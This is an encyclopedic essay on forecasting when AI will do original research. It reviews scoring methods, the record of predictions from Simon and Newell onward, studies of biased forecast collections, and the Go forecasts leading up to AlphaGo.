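# Forecasting when AI will do original research: the record in Go, mathematics and science, and why the dates are unreliable

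## What it means to forecast when AI will do original research

A forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will do original research is a prediction of the date by which a machine will produce new knowledge, such as the first proof of a theorem or a scientific discovery that experts accept as new. AI researchers have published such predictions since the 1950s, often alongside predictions about chess or Go. Many of the early dates passed without the predicted event, while some events of the last decade came years before most forecasters expected them. How much blame the forecasters deserve depends on exactly what they predicted and how sure they claimed to be, and the surviving record of both is incomplete.

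### Four levels of achievement

The narrowest achievement is winning a closed game. The rules define every legal move, each game ends, and the final position shows who won, so a program can play against itself millions of times and learn from the results. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is an example.

Solving set problems with known answers is more demanding. The best-known test is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils, where AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. Liu writes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) that the comparison with chess still fits such contests reasonably well. They have a fixed syllabus and a large archive of past papers to train on, and every problem has a solution.

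None of that holds when the task is to settle an open problem chosen by others, meaning a question in mathematics or science that has no accepted answer yet. Nobody can promise that an answer exists or that known methods will reach it, and some statements are undecidable from the standard axioms. A technique that worked on one problem often fails on the next. Liu adds that a single wrong lemma invalidates everything built on it, and that researchers can't easily tell along the way whether a partial result is progress. The AI proofs of 2026 are in this category, the most famous being November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

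At the remaining level, a system chooses worthwhile problems itself. Liu describes research as a loop of noticing something, conjecturing an explanation, solving, checking, understanding, communicating and applying. His AI systems handle only the solving and checking. Nobody has a good test for choosing problems. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report on a project in which mathematicians try out AI systems on research problems. They admit that they have no concrete proposals for measuring whether a system can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Without such a test, nobody can check a forecast of when AI will reach this level. The skill is also getting scarcer relative to need. According to *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), AI agents already generate conjectures and lemmas faster than anyone can read them, which leaves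 selection as the bottleneck.

Some cases fall between levels. The First Proof problems are ones that mathematicians had solved but not published, so they look open to an AI system, but each is known to have a proof of at most eight pages. For seven of the ten problems in the second batch, tested around the start of June 2026, at least one of four systems earned a passing grade. None made substantial progress on the one in metric geometry. On the third batch, in October, an academic system called ProofCouncil got nine of ten correct, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Problems listed as open can also turn out to have been solved already. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia on 700 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions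 that a public database listed as open. One of them, posed in 1980, was nearly identical to a problem in a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

"Novel research ability" properly means the ability to settle open problems and choose worthwhile ones. It doesn't include winning games or olympiads, however hard they are. Commentators rarely keep to this definition, so the same prediction can be judged right or wrong. Suppose someone had predicted in 1980 that a computer would settle an open mathematical problem by 2000. Liu recounts that in 1996 the program EQP proved that every Robbins algebra is Boolean, a question open since the 1930s, but regards the proof as more or less a brute-force search in which the computer proposed no new idea. Whether the prediction came true depends on whether the problem had to be settled with a new idea, which the prediction didn't specify.

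In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) states an "AI Capability Conjecture" that some AI tools will soon, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields with some rate of success. The conjecture is a template, and the forecast changes with what each "some" is taken to mean. Two people who agree that AI will "soon do research mathematics" may therefore have dates in mind that are decades apart.

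Two assessments from the spring of 2026 show why a forecast must specify how much human supervision is allowed. Feng and colleagues grade results on two scales, one for how much of the work the AI did and one for how much the result matters to mathematics. In March they classed a paper on certain constants in arithmetic geometry as essentially autonomous and of publishable quality, although humans had posed the questions. In April *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) reported no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, outside searches through a predetermined space. Later results made that judgement out of date, but a referee deciding that April whether "autonomous mathematical discovery" had happened could have defended either answer. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that researchers in the sciences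 also report autonomy separately from the importance of the discovery, using six levels of autonomy.

### The parts of a timing forecast

A usable forecast needs a milestone, which is the achievement being dated, and resolution criteria, which are the written rules for deciding whether and when it has happened. For a proof of a famous conjecture, the rules might specify who must accept the proof, whether a computer check is enough, and how much help a mathematician may give. They must also specify which stage of development counts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when ordinary products use it, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects human-level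 AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

Forecasting platforms, which pool the probabilities of many participants, need criteria that someone can verify. Sarma and colleagues point out that such criteria narrow the target. A narrower target is easier to reach, so the platforms' dates for human-level AI are probably earlier than those from surveys that define it more broadly.

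The next part of a forecast is a probability for each date. A forecaster might give a milestone a 10% chance of happening by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2065. The median date is then 2040, by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The years from 2030 to 2065 form an 80% interval, with a 10% chance that the event happens earlier and a 10% chance that it happens later or never. News reports tend to give only the median and omit the interval, whose width shows how uncertain the forecaster is. The wording of the question also matters. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, a page by a research group that collects such forecasts, notes modest evidence that people give later dates when asked how likely an event is by a certain year than when asked in which year it will reach a certain likelihood.

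Forecasters use several methods to reach these numbers, often in combination. The simplest is to ask someone who knows the field for their own estimate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the largest exercise of this kind and collected predictions from 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023.

Another way to forecast is to start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. If mathematicians settled five problems from a list of fifty over 25 years, each problem had roughly a 0.4% chance of being settled per year, or about 4% over a decade. This estimate assumes that the next decade will resemble the past, and a new kind of problem solver could make that assumption false. There is also no base rate for something a machine has never done before.

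Trend extrapolation extends the measured trend in past progress until it reaches a target. If a system's test score has risen from 40% to 60% in two years, it will reach 80% in two more if the trend stays linear. The forecaster assumes that it will, and that scoring 80% on the test amounts to the achievement people care about.

### Scoring

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 2% to an event that then happened scores (0.02 − 1)², or about 0.96, which is close to the worst possible score. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

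| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9604 | 0.0004 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't control the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so stating a probability above or below q makes the expected score worse.

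Still, one heavy penalty is weak evidence of poor forecasting. If a forecaster gives 2% to each of 20 independent events, and 2% is the correct probability every time, there is about a 33% chance that at least one happens (1 − 0.98²⁰). A critic could then cite that 2% as a blunder. Three or more surprises would be stronger evidence, since the chance of that under the same assumptions is only about 0.7%.

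AI milestones, however, are not independent. A better training method may bring an olympiad medal, a coding record and a new proof within the same year. In the extreme case, all 20 events depend on a single breakthrough that has a 2% chance. The forecaster then sees no surprises 98% of the time and 20 surprises the other 2%. Those 20 misses would reflect one mistake about the breakthrough, so counting them separately would badly overstate the evidence against the forecaster. Counting a run of successes separately can overstate the evidence in the forecaster's favor in the same way.

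Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) gives the example of a forecaster who is right half the time. This person is well calibrated if they stated 50% confidence in each forecast, but very overconfident if they stated 90%. The average Brier scores would be 0.25 and 0.41, respectively. Calibration alone takes no skill, since anyone can achieve it by giving heads a 50% chance before each toss of a fair coin. Muehlhauser therefore also wants forecasts compared with a baseline, such as a simple continuation of the past trend, to find out whether the forecaster's effort added anything.

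Critics who call AI dates unreliable may mean that the dates are wrong on average in one direction. If the median dates for a set of milestones are ten years too late on average, a reader can subtract ten years from the next one. Critics may also mean that the stated uncertainty is too narrow. Across many forecasts, about eight in ten 80% intervals should contain the actual date. If only four in ten do, shifting the dates won't fix them, and the reader has to widen the intervals and plan for a wider range of years. A group of forecasters can have either fault without the other. For example, dates that are decades too early in one generation and years too late in the next may average out to almost no bias, even though the intervals are too narrow in both periods.

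Scoring timing forecasts only on milestones that have already happened makes even sound forecasters look too slow, because the sample includes the early arrivals and misses those still to come. A fair score also counts the forecast dates that passed without the event.

### Which old forecasts are usable

A forecast can be scored only if someone wrote it down beforehand with a date attached. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, in *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts*, add that the event must be definite enough for people to settle whether it occurred, and that the forecaster's certainty must be given as a numerical probability. Few old predictions meet these conditions. Muehlhauser looked for past forecasting exercises that reached at least ten years ahead, but learned little about how accurate they had been. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach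 380 parts per million by 2000 is precise enough to judge. A 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is too vague, because it leaves unclear whether a program would count if it did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else. Even the precise forecasts seldom included a probability, and words such as "possibly" mean very different things to different people.

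Without scores, people judge long-range forecasting by anecdote. Muehlhauser observes that believers list predictions that look prescient, while skeptics list the famous failures. In an earlier study, Muehlhauser (2016) traced some famous AI failures to their sources, and in context several looked like weaker examples of failed forecasts. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and later called the quotation made up. The article was careless elsewhere too, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, did write in 1960 that machines would within twenty years be capable of any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in some manual work, some problem solving and some face-to-face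 services, so it is unclear whether he was predicting human-level AI.

People's later recollections of their forecasts can't safely replace the original documents. Minsky later recalled that he had shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who put intelligent machines anywhere from four to four hundred years away. The earliest evidence of this that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1981, so Minsky's opinion in 1970 remains uncertain. Hindsight also affects historians. Muehlhauser was impressed by a critique of AI that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published in 1965, but conceded that he would never know how it reads to someone who doesn't know what happened in the next fifty years.

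Collections of predictions are also skewed toward early dates, because a person who expects AI in ten years has much more reason to write a book about it than one who expects it in a hundred. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives a hypothetical example in which ten people write books about the year 2050, each expecting human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 have occasion to mention it, so only their predictions are recorded. Collectors can add to the bias. One dataset counted the futurist Ray Kurzweil's bet that a machine would pass the Turing test, a test of humanlike conversation, by 2029 as a prediction, but didn't count Mitchell Kapor's bet against it. From a comparison with surveys, AI Impacts very roughly estimates that the total effect on median dates is less than a decade, which is far too small to explain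 errors of several decades.

The record also depends on whose forecasts it includes. Optimists are more likely to enter a field, and AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* finds that most recorded predictions come from AI researchers. Many of these researchers are specialists in human-level AI, whose dates run roughly two decades earlier than those of their colleagues. Muehlhauser could place about 70% of the 65 forecasts he examined in three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Most early AI papers gave no date for human-level machines. Authors who had doubts may have had less reason to give one, in which case the published record makes the field of the 1960s look more optimistic than it was.

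Reported outcomes are similarly biased. Tao complains that the public hears about AI successes but not failures, and that developers often don't say how many attempts they made or how much human help the system had. A forecaster may therefore be unable to tell whether a milestone has been reached if it depends on a success rate or on a machine working alone.

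## Published predictions from 1957 onward and the studies that scored them

Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell made the best-known dated predictions in the field. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, printed a talk that Simon had given on November 14, 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. They predicted four things for the next ten years:

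- A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competition.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

### Why Simon and Newell expected this within ten years

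Conversable Economist's *1957: When machines that think, learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of Simon and Newell's reasoning. Operations research, the mathematical study of how to run factories and supply lines, had so far dealt with what they called well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Most executive decisions are ill-structured, because the goal is vague or nobody has a workable procedure for reaching it. Simon's example was an executive drafting a sick-leave policy, who has to find words rather than numbers.

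Simon and Newell believed they had begun to understand how people handle such problems. People use heuristics, which are rules of thumb for picking out a few promising options and ignoring the rest, and computers can follow such rules too. Simon and Newell therefore expected the range of problems machines could handle to grow until it matched the range people could handle.

Simon warned his audience that working examples were "still very few". He, Newell and Cliff Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs for theorems in logic. Another program had learned to tell two letters apart, one played a fair game of checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess. Simon said he couldn't give the detailed evidence in the talk, and he attached no probabilities to the four predictions.

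Some people objected immediately. In a letter to the journal, *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958), the mathematician Richard Bellman mockingly advised would-be prophets to follow a "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. Simon and Newell's *Reply* (1958) addressed his charges that they had been incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Hans Berliner, a strong chess player who later built the chess program HITECH, recalls on the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Herbert Simon* that he read about the program behind the chess prediction and laughed, because he knew too much about chess.

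### How the four predictions turned out

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in May 1997, almost thirty years after the deadline. The wording of the prediction was still open to dispute. Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, argued that Deep Blue had not yet earned the title of world champion, because IBM had tuned it to beat Kasparov and it would probably have failed in the championship's qualifying rounds.

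Simon defended his predictions. He told Stewart (1994), in *Herbert A. Simon*, that three of the four had come true on time and that he had missed on chess "by a factor of four", because a computer champion would take 40 years rather than 10. He had expected a huge increase in effort on computer chess that never came. The 40-year figure was itself a forecast, made three years before Deep Blue's win, and it was right to within about six months.

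But Deep Blue won by brute force rather than by the selective search that Simon and Newell had based their prediction on. Simon explained to Stewart that human players have to be selective because, with about 20 possible moves at each turn, a move, a reply and another move already lead to 8,000 positions. Grandmasters seldom consider more than 100. Simon's own program MATER, which looked for checkmating attacks, kept to the same limit, whereas the best chess computer of 1994 examined 50 million positions before each move. Gobet, in *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, recalls that Simon was pleased that Deep Blue won but disappointed that it did so by brute force.

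The method that won the match matters for the talk's larger claim. If human-like heuristics had won, the same approach might have carried over to ill-structured problems, such as a sick-leave policy. Searching millions of chess positions did not help with those problems. Simon told Stewart that Bellman had compared progress in AI to climbing a tree to get to the moon, and the comparison was fair for chess.

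Simon's claim about the other three predictions depends on looser wording than he used in 1957. He originally predicted that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". In 1994 he remembered predicting that it would prove a significant one, leaving out "discover" and "new", and he didn't tell Stewart which theorem he meant. The Logic Theorist's theorems weren't new, since they came from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. SAM's lemma is a better candidate, but it is hard to call important. Mathematicians obtained this small result in lattice theory in the 1960s while working interactively with a program.

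The four-colour theorem was certainly important. It states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match, and the question dates from 1852. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and then used more than a thousand hours of computer time to check that it couldn't contain any of them. No person could have done that checking by hand. But people had posed the question, found the strategy and decided what to check, so the computer didn't discover the theorem. If we are generous and count working through the cases as proving it, the prediction came true nine years late.

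EQP's 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture fits better, because the program found the missing argument itself after about eight days of searching. But a person had proposed this theorem too. If this is the right milestone, it came 29 years later than predicted, almost exactly as late as the one in chess.

Simon judged the music prediction himself. He played unidentified recordings of computer compositions to several professional musicians, who told him they found the music aesthetically interesting. He also conceded that one could quibble over whether "most" psychological theories had become programs. A judge who held him to the 1957 wording would probably have counted only the music prediction as correct, if any. Yet in an email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology"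 and said he would make them again.

### Dreyfus, Levy and Hofstadter on chess

Hubert Dreyfus compared AI to alchemy in his 1965 report for RAND and expected optimism about the field to fade. He pointed out that a ten-year-old had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) credits him with seeing that decent chess computers were still a long way off.

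Armstrong and colleagues compare Dreyfus with the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name. The organisers had proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form abstractions. They included some of the leading experts on computing and had a careful, detailed plan, while Dreyfus had no background in the field. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the organisers should have been the more reliable forecasters by every reasonable standard of the time, but Dreyfus turned out to be more reliable.

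Their praise is a little generous about chess, because a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT beat Dreyfus in 1967. But Dreyfus was an amateur, and he was right to doubt that a computer would be champion by the end of that year.

How well his other doubts have held up depends on how one reads them. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", but Muehlhauser finds that elsewhere in the report Dreyfus made clear he meant a computer programmed with the techniques of the time. Read that way, his view that computers couldn't cope with the ambiguity of human language still looks right, though language models have since proved him wrong if he meant all digital computers.

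In 1968 the Scottish chess master David Levy bet John McCarthy and other AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, one of the strongest programs of the day, though he lost one game of the match. In February 1979, according to ChessBase's *Computer chess history*, Levy failed to win a long game in Hamburg against the next version, Chess 4.8. Ten years later the program Deep Thought beat him 4–0.

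Levy's bet had a fixed deadline and an indisputable result. It also concerned something he knew well, how far the programs were below his own level. But winning one bet is little evidence of forecasting skill. Accepting even odds shows only that the bettor thinks he will probably win, so Levy might have been 55% sure or 99% sure.

Douglas Hofstadter's forecast was wrong about the kind of program that would win at chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he speculated that no program devoted only to chess could ever beat everyone. He thought a program that strong would need general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to talk about poetry. In 1997 Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Kasparov.

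Simon's optimism and Hofstadter's pessimism both came from expecting that a machine able to win at championship chess would also have general intelligence, and this was a bigger mistake than any particular date. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 history in which Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck report that many early AI researchers saw the essence of great chess playing as the core of human intellectual behaviour. Simon believed that the general methods already existed, so he expected a champion soon. Hofstadter ruled out a champion that had no other abilities.

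### Scoring 95 predictions of human-level AI

A few famous cases can't show how well forecasters do in general, so Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered them from the literature for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit then called the Singularity Institute. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

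Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% probability, or the median estimate from a group of experts. Some phrases needed a judgement call, such as "within thirty years", which could mean an end date or a range whose midpoint is fifteen years away.

The predicted dates for human-level AI commonly differed by fifty years, but many were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This was true of 21 of the 62 predictions (34%) that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 (39%) that they attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise made no detectable difference, and that newer predictions might well contain the same errors as the failed ones.

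They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found little support for it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected date of death.

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces it to a misread spreadsheet column, and both authors agree. The dataset recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, not whether that person was an expert. The label "expert authority", given to 62 entries, covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Experts who argued from a model were counted as non-experts, and five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the mathematician I. J. Good, appeared in both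 groups. The 2014 paper repeated the faulty comparison.

Armstrong also sorted the predictions by the forecasters' line of work. In the table, "AGI researchers" are those who work specifically on human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence.

| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
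| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong calls the data incredibly sparse, but the groups' predicted dates appear to differ. This difference weakens the argument that experts must know nothing because their dates match everyone else's. It doesn't show that experts know more, since optimists may be more likely to take up work on human-level AI.

AI Impacts (2015) also recoded the dates. Under Armstrong's rule, predictions of AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could end up 50 years apart, although the people making them probably meant much the same. AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year by which each person implied AI was more likely than not, and the latest year by which they implied it was less likely than not. The median date moved only a little, from 2030 to 2037 on the first measure and to 2033 on the second.

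The recoded data give limited support to the idea that AI is always twenty years away. The year of a prediction was only weakly correlated (0.13) with how far ahead it placed AI, as one would expect if each generation repeated the same number. However, most of the predictions come from a single twenty-year period, so they would probably look alike anyway. The six oldest predictions all placed AI sooner than the whole set's median of 30 years. The chance of that happening by luck is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%, so the earliest forecasters seem to have been unusually optimistic.

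AI Impacts accepts weak evidence of clustering around twenty years but finds little sign that a bias caused it. Open Philanthropy (2016) offers the milder explanation that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because ten years feels like the soonest reasonable answer when there is no clear path to it. Armstrong's coding may also have contributed, since the midpoint of "within forty years" is twenty. The clustering still became common knowledge, and Müller and Bostrom (2016) mention it as background to their own survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

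Even if forecasters habitually said "twenty years," their forecasts wouldn't all be wrong. Someone who said it in 2010 was predicting 2030, which is still in the future. About half of the forecasts in the collection can't be scored yet for the same reason.

### How widespread the early optimism was

Muehlhauser accepts that several founders of AI expected human-level machines within a few decades, and puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. I. J. Good, one of the few who gave a range, is a clear example. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would take on the hardest problems of science. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine around 1994, give or take ten years. His central date had moved about fifteen years later in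 eleven years, although the milestone had changed somewhat too. All of these dates passed without the machines he predicted, so even his wide ranges were too narrow.

Other prominent scientists were unconvinced. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, that his general picture of computers was almost completely false. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". Marvin Minsky then offered to bet that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, would eventually read handwriting faster than a person, and Pierce asked whether he would live long enough to see it. Claude Shannon, one of the Dartmouth organisers, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

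Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the optimists if he had spent fewer than 15 hours reading and talking mostly to them. He thinks that more than 40 hours of serious study would have brought him closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce.

He also points out that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as something to expect soon. The MIRI collection has only three individual forecasts of it from 1971 to 1992, all extrapolated from the growth of computing power. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. The disappointment over expert systems was therefore not a second wave of failed predictions of human-level AI, though it is commonly described as one.

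The collection is also not a fair sample of opinion. Of the 65 forecasts that Muehlhauser sorted, 23 came from a single series of interviews and 18 from the circle of 1990s futurists. Most of those interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created, and one of MIRI's co-founders belonged to the circle of futurists. The people who searched for forecasts worked for MIRI and may have collected the ones that were easiest for them to find. Muehlhauser suspects that people with contacts in machine learning would have assembled a rather different set.

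One well-sourced quotation is enough to show that an eminent researcher held a view. AI Impacts points out that when predicted dates differ by a century, many of them must be wrong by decades, although their distribution may still be informative. But quotations can't show how common a view was or how often experts err, because nobody knows how many others had an opinion and never published it. Finding that out requires putting the same question to a defined group and counting all the answers. In the earliest such survey Muehlhauser found, a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50, which is a more cautious picture than the famous quotations give.

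## Go: who predicted what before 2016

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, critics who thought chess was too narrow a test of intelligence pointed to the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Go is a better test of forecasters than chess or human-level AI because the outcome was clear, several people had named a date or a deadline, and ratings showed how fast the programs had been improving.

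### Why the chess methods failed

A chess program like Deep Blue lists every legal move and every possible reply, as far ahead as time allows. It then scores the positions it reaches, mostly by adding up the values of the pieces. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that the program probably judged any single position no better than a middling amateur, but won because it judged 200 million positions every second.

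Go has far more positions to search than chess. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, estimates that a chess game lasts about 80 moves, with about 35 choices at each, and a Go game about 150 moves, with about 250 choices at each. That gives roughly 35⁸⁰ possible games of chess, a number with 124 digits, and 250¹⁵⁰ possible games of Go, a number with 360 digits.

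Scoring the positions is an even bigger problem, according to *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* (IEEE Spectrum, 2014) by Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto, who built game-playing programs at the University of Alberta. In chess, a queen is worth more than a pawn almost anywhere on the board, but the value of a Go stone depends on whether the opponent will eventually capture the group it belongs to. Hsu estimated that a program might have to search between 1,000 and a million positions to settle the fate of one group, and a typical game has more than ten such groups, which affect one another.

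From about 2005, programmers got around the scoring problem with Monte Carlo tree search. The program picks a promising position, plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, and adds the result to the statistics of every move that led to that position. It then extends its tree of moves by one position and starts again. If random games after move A end in a win 73% of the time and those after move B 54%, A is probably better. The program runs most of its simulations on moves that have done well, but keeps trying a few it has rarely tested. It finally plays the move with the most wins rather than the highest win percentage, because 65,000 wins in 100,000 simulations are better evidence than 7 in 10.

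Programs improved quickly with this method. In 2009 Fuego, the Alberta group's program, beat the top professional Chou Chun-hsun without a handicap, though on a small board of 9 by 9 lines. On the full board, programs still played at the level of strong amateurs. Crazy Stone beat the Japanese professional Yoshio Ishida in 2013, but with a four-stone handicap, meaning four free moves at the start, and Ishida was decades past his best.

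AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks. One of them, the policy network, assigns a probability to each legal move. Silver and colleagues first trained it on 30 million positions from games on KGS, an online Go server, until it predicted the human player's next move 57.0% of the time. The best earlier result by another group was 44.4%. They then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it toward the moves that won. Without searching ahead, the copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

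The value network estimates who will win from a given position, a judgement that earlier programmers had been unable to write down. It came close to the accuracy of simulated games played with the strong policy network while using 15,000 times less computation. When Silver and colleagues trained it on positions from complete human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone. They solved this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that AlphaGo's policy network had played against itself.

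During the search, AlphaGo chooses the move *a* in position *s* with the highest Q(*s*, *a*) + u(*s*, *a*). Q is the average result of the simulations through that move so far. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore starts with the moves a strong human would consider, and a move's bonus shrinks as evidence about it builds up. To score a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast simulated game. The version that weighted the two equally won at least 95% of its games against versions with other settings.

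### The forecasts from 1997 to 2015

The astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, told *The New York Times* in 1997 that it might take a computer a hundred years or even longer to beat humans at Go. Smithsonian magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* repeats his reason, which was that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of learning. The weakness of existing programs was poor evidence of how fast they would improve. Some specialists were just as pessimistic. Schaeffer said in 2014 that ten years earlier he hadn't expected a computer to beat the grandmasters in his lifetime.

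Hsu predicted in 2007 that someone could build a Go machine of world-champion strength within ten years, using the brute-force search that had worked for Deep Blue. Unlike Hut, he gave a calculation. Known techniques for discarding bad lines of play would cut the number of positions so much that a machine as fast as Deep Blue could look 12 moves ahead in Go. Scoring each of those positions could mean examining up to a million more, so the machine would need to be about a million times faster than Deep Blue. Hsu expected a 100-fold speedup from putting a modern design on a single chip, another from running 480 such chips together, and a third from ten more years of progress in chip making.

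AlphaGo met Hsu's deadline with about a year to spare, but by a different method from the brute-force search he had expected. Silver and Hassabis (2016) note in *AlphaGo*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, that Deep Blue searched thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo did. Herbert Simon had made the opposite mistake about chess, expecting selective search to beat brute force. Hsu had a personal interest in his forecast, since he was organising a student project at Microsoft to test the idea.

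In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated from the past improvement of Go programs. He estimated that they would reach the level of the best humans in four years, around 2015, which was about a year too early.

Experts made an embarrassing forecast about Go in June 2012, at the Association for Computing Machinery's celebration of the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. The organisers expected 33 winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. During a panel discussion, someone asked when a computer would beat the best humans at Go. Ken Thompson, the inventor of the Unix operating system and a pioneer of computer chess, answered first. He recalled a computer chess championship around 1980 where participants had to guess when a program would beat the world champion, and said that everyone but him had been far too optimistic. He was very pessimistic about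 Go as well. The moderator then asked for a show of hands, starting at 90 years and coming down ten years at a time. When he reached "less than 10 years", one man was left, and the audience laughed.

Thompson's story was a poor guide to Go. His own guess for chess had been 2011, which was 14 years too late. But the audience heard this warning against optimism from a great authority on the subject, just before they had to make their own predictions in public.

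The vote is also weaker evidence than it looks. Few of those present worked on Go. The moderator seems to have meant "within 90 years", while some people apparently heard "about 90 years from now". Quite a few people raised their hands at ten years, and some of them may have expected a win within the decade but lowered their hands because "less than 10" sounded much sooner. Many others never raised a hand, which could mean they thought it would take more than a century or had no opinion. Counting down from a high number may also have pushed the answers later. The audience was probably too pessimistic on the whole, but a median date can't be worked out from the vote.

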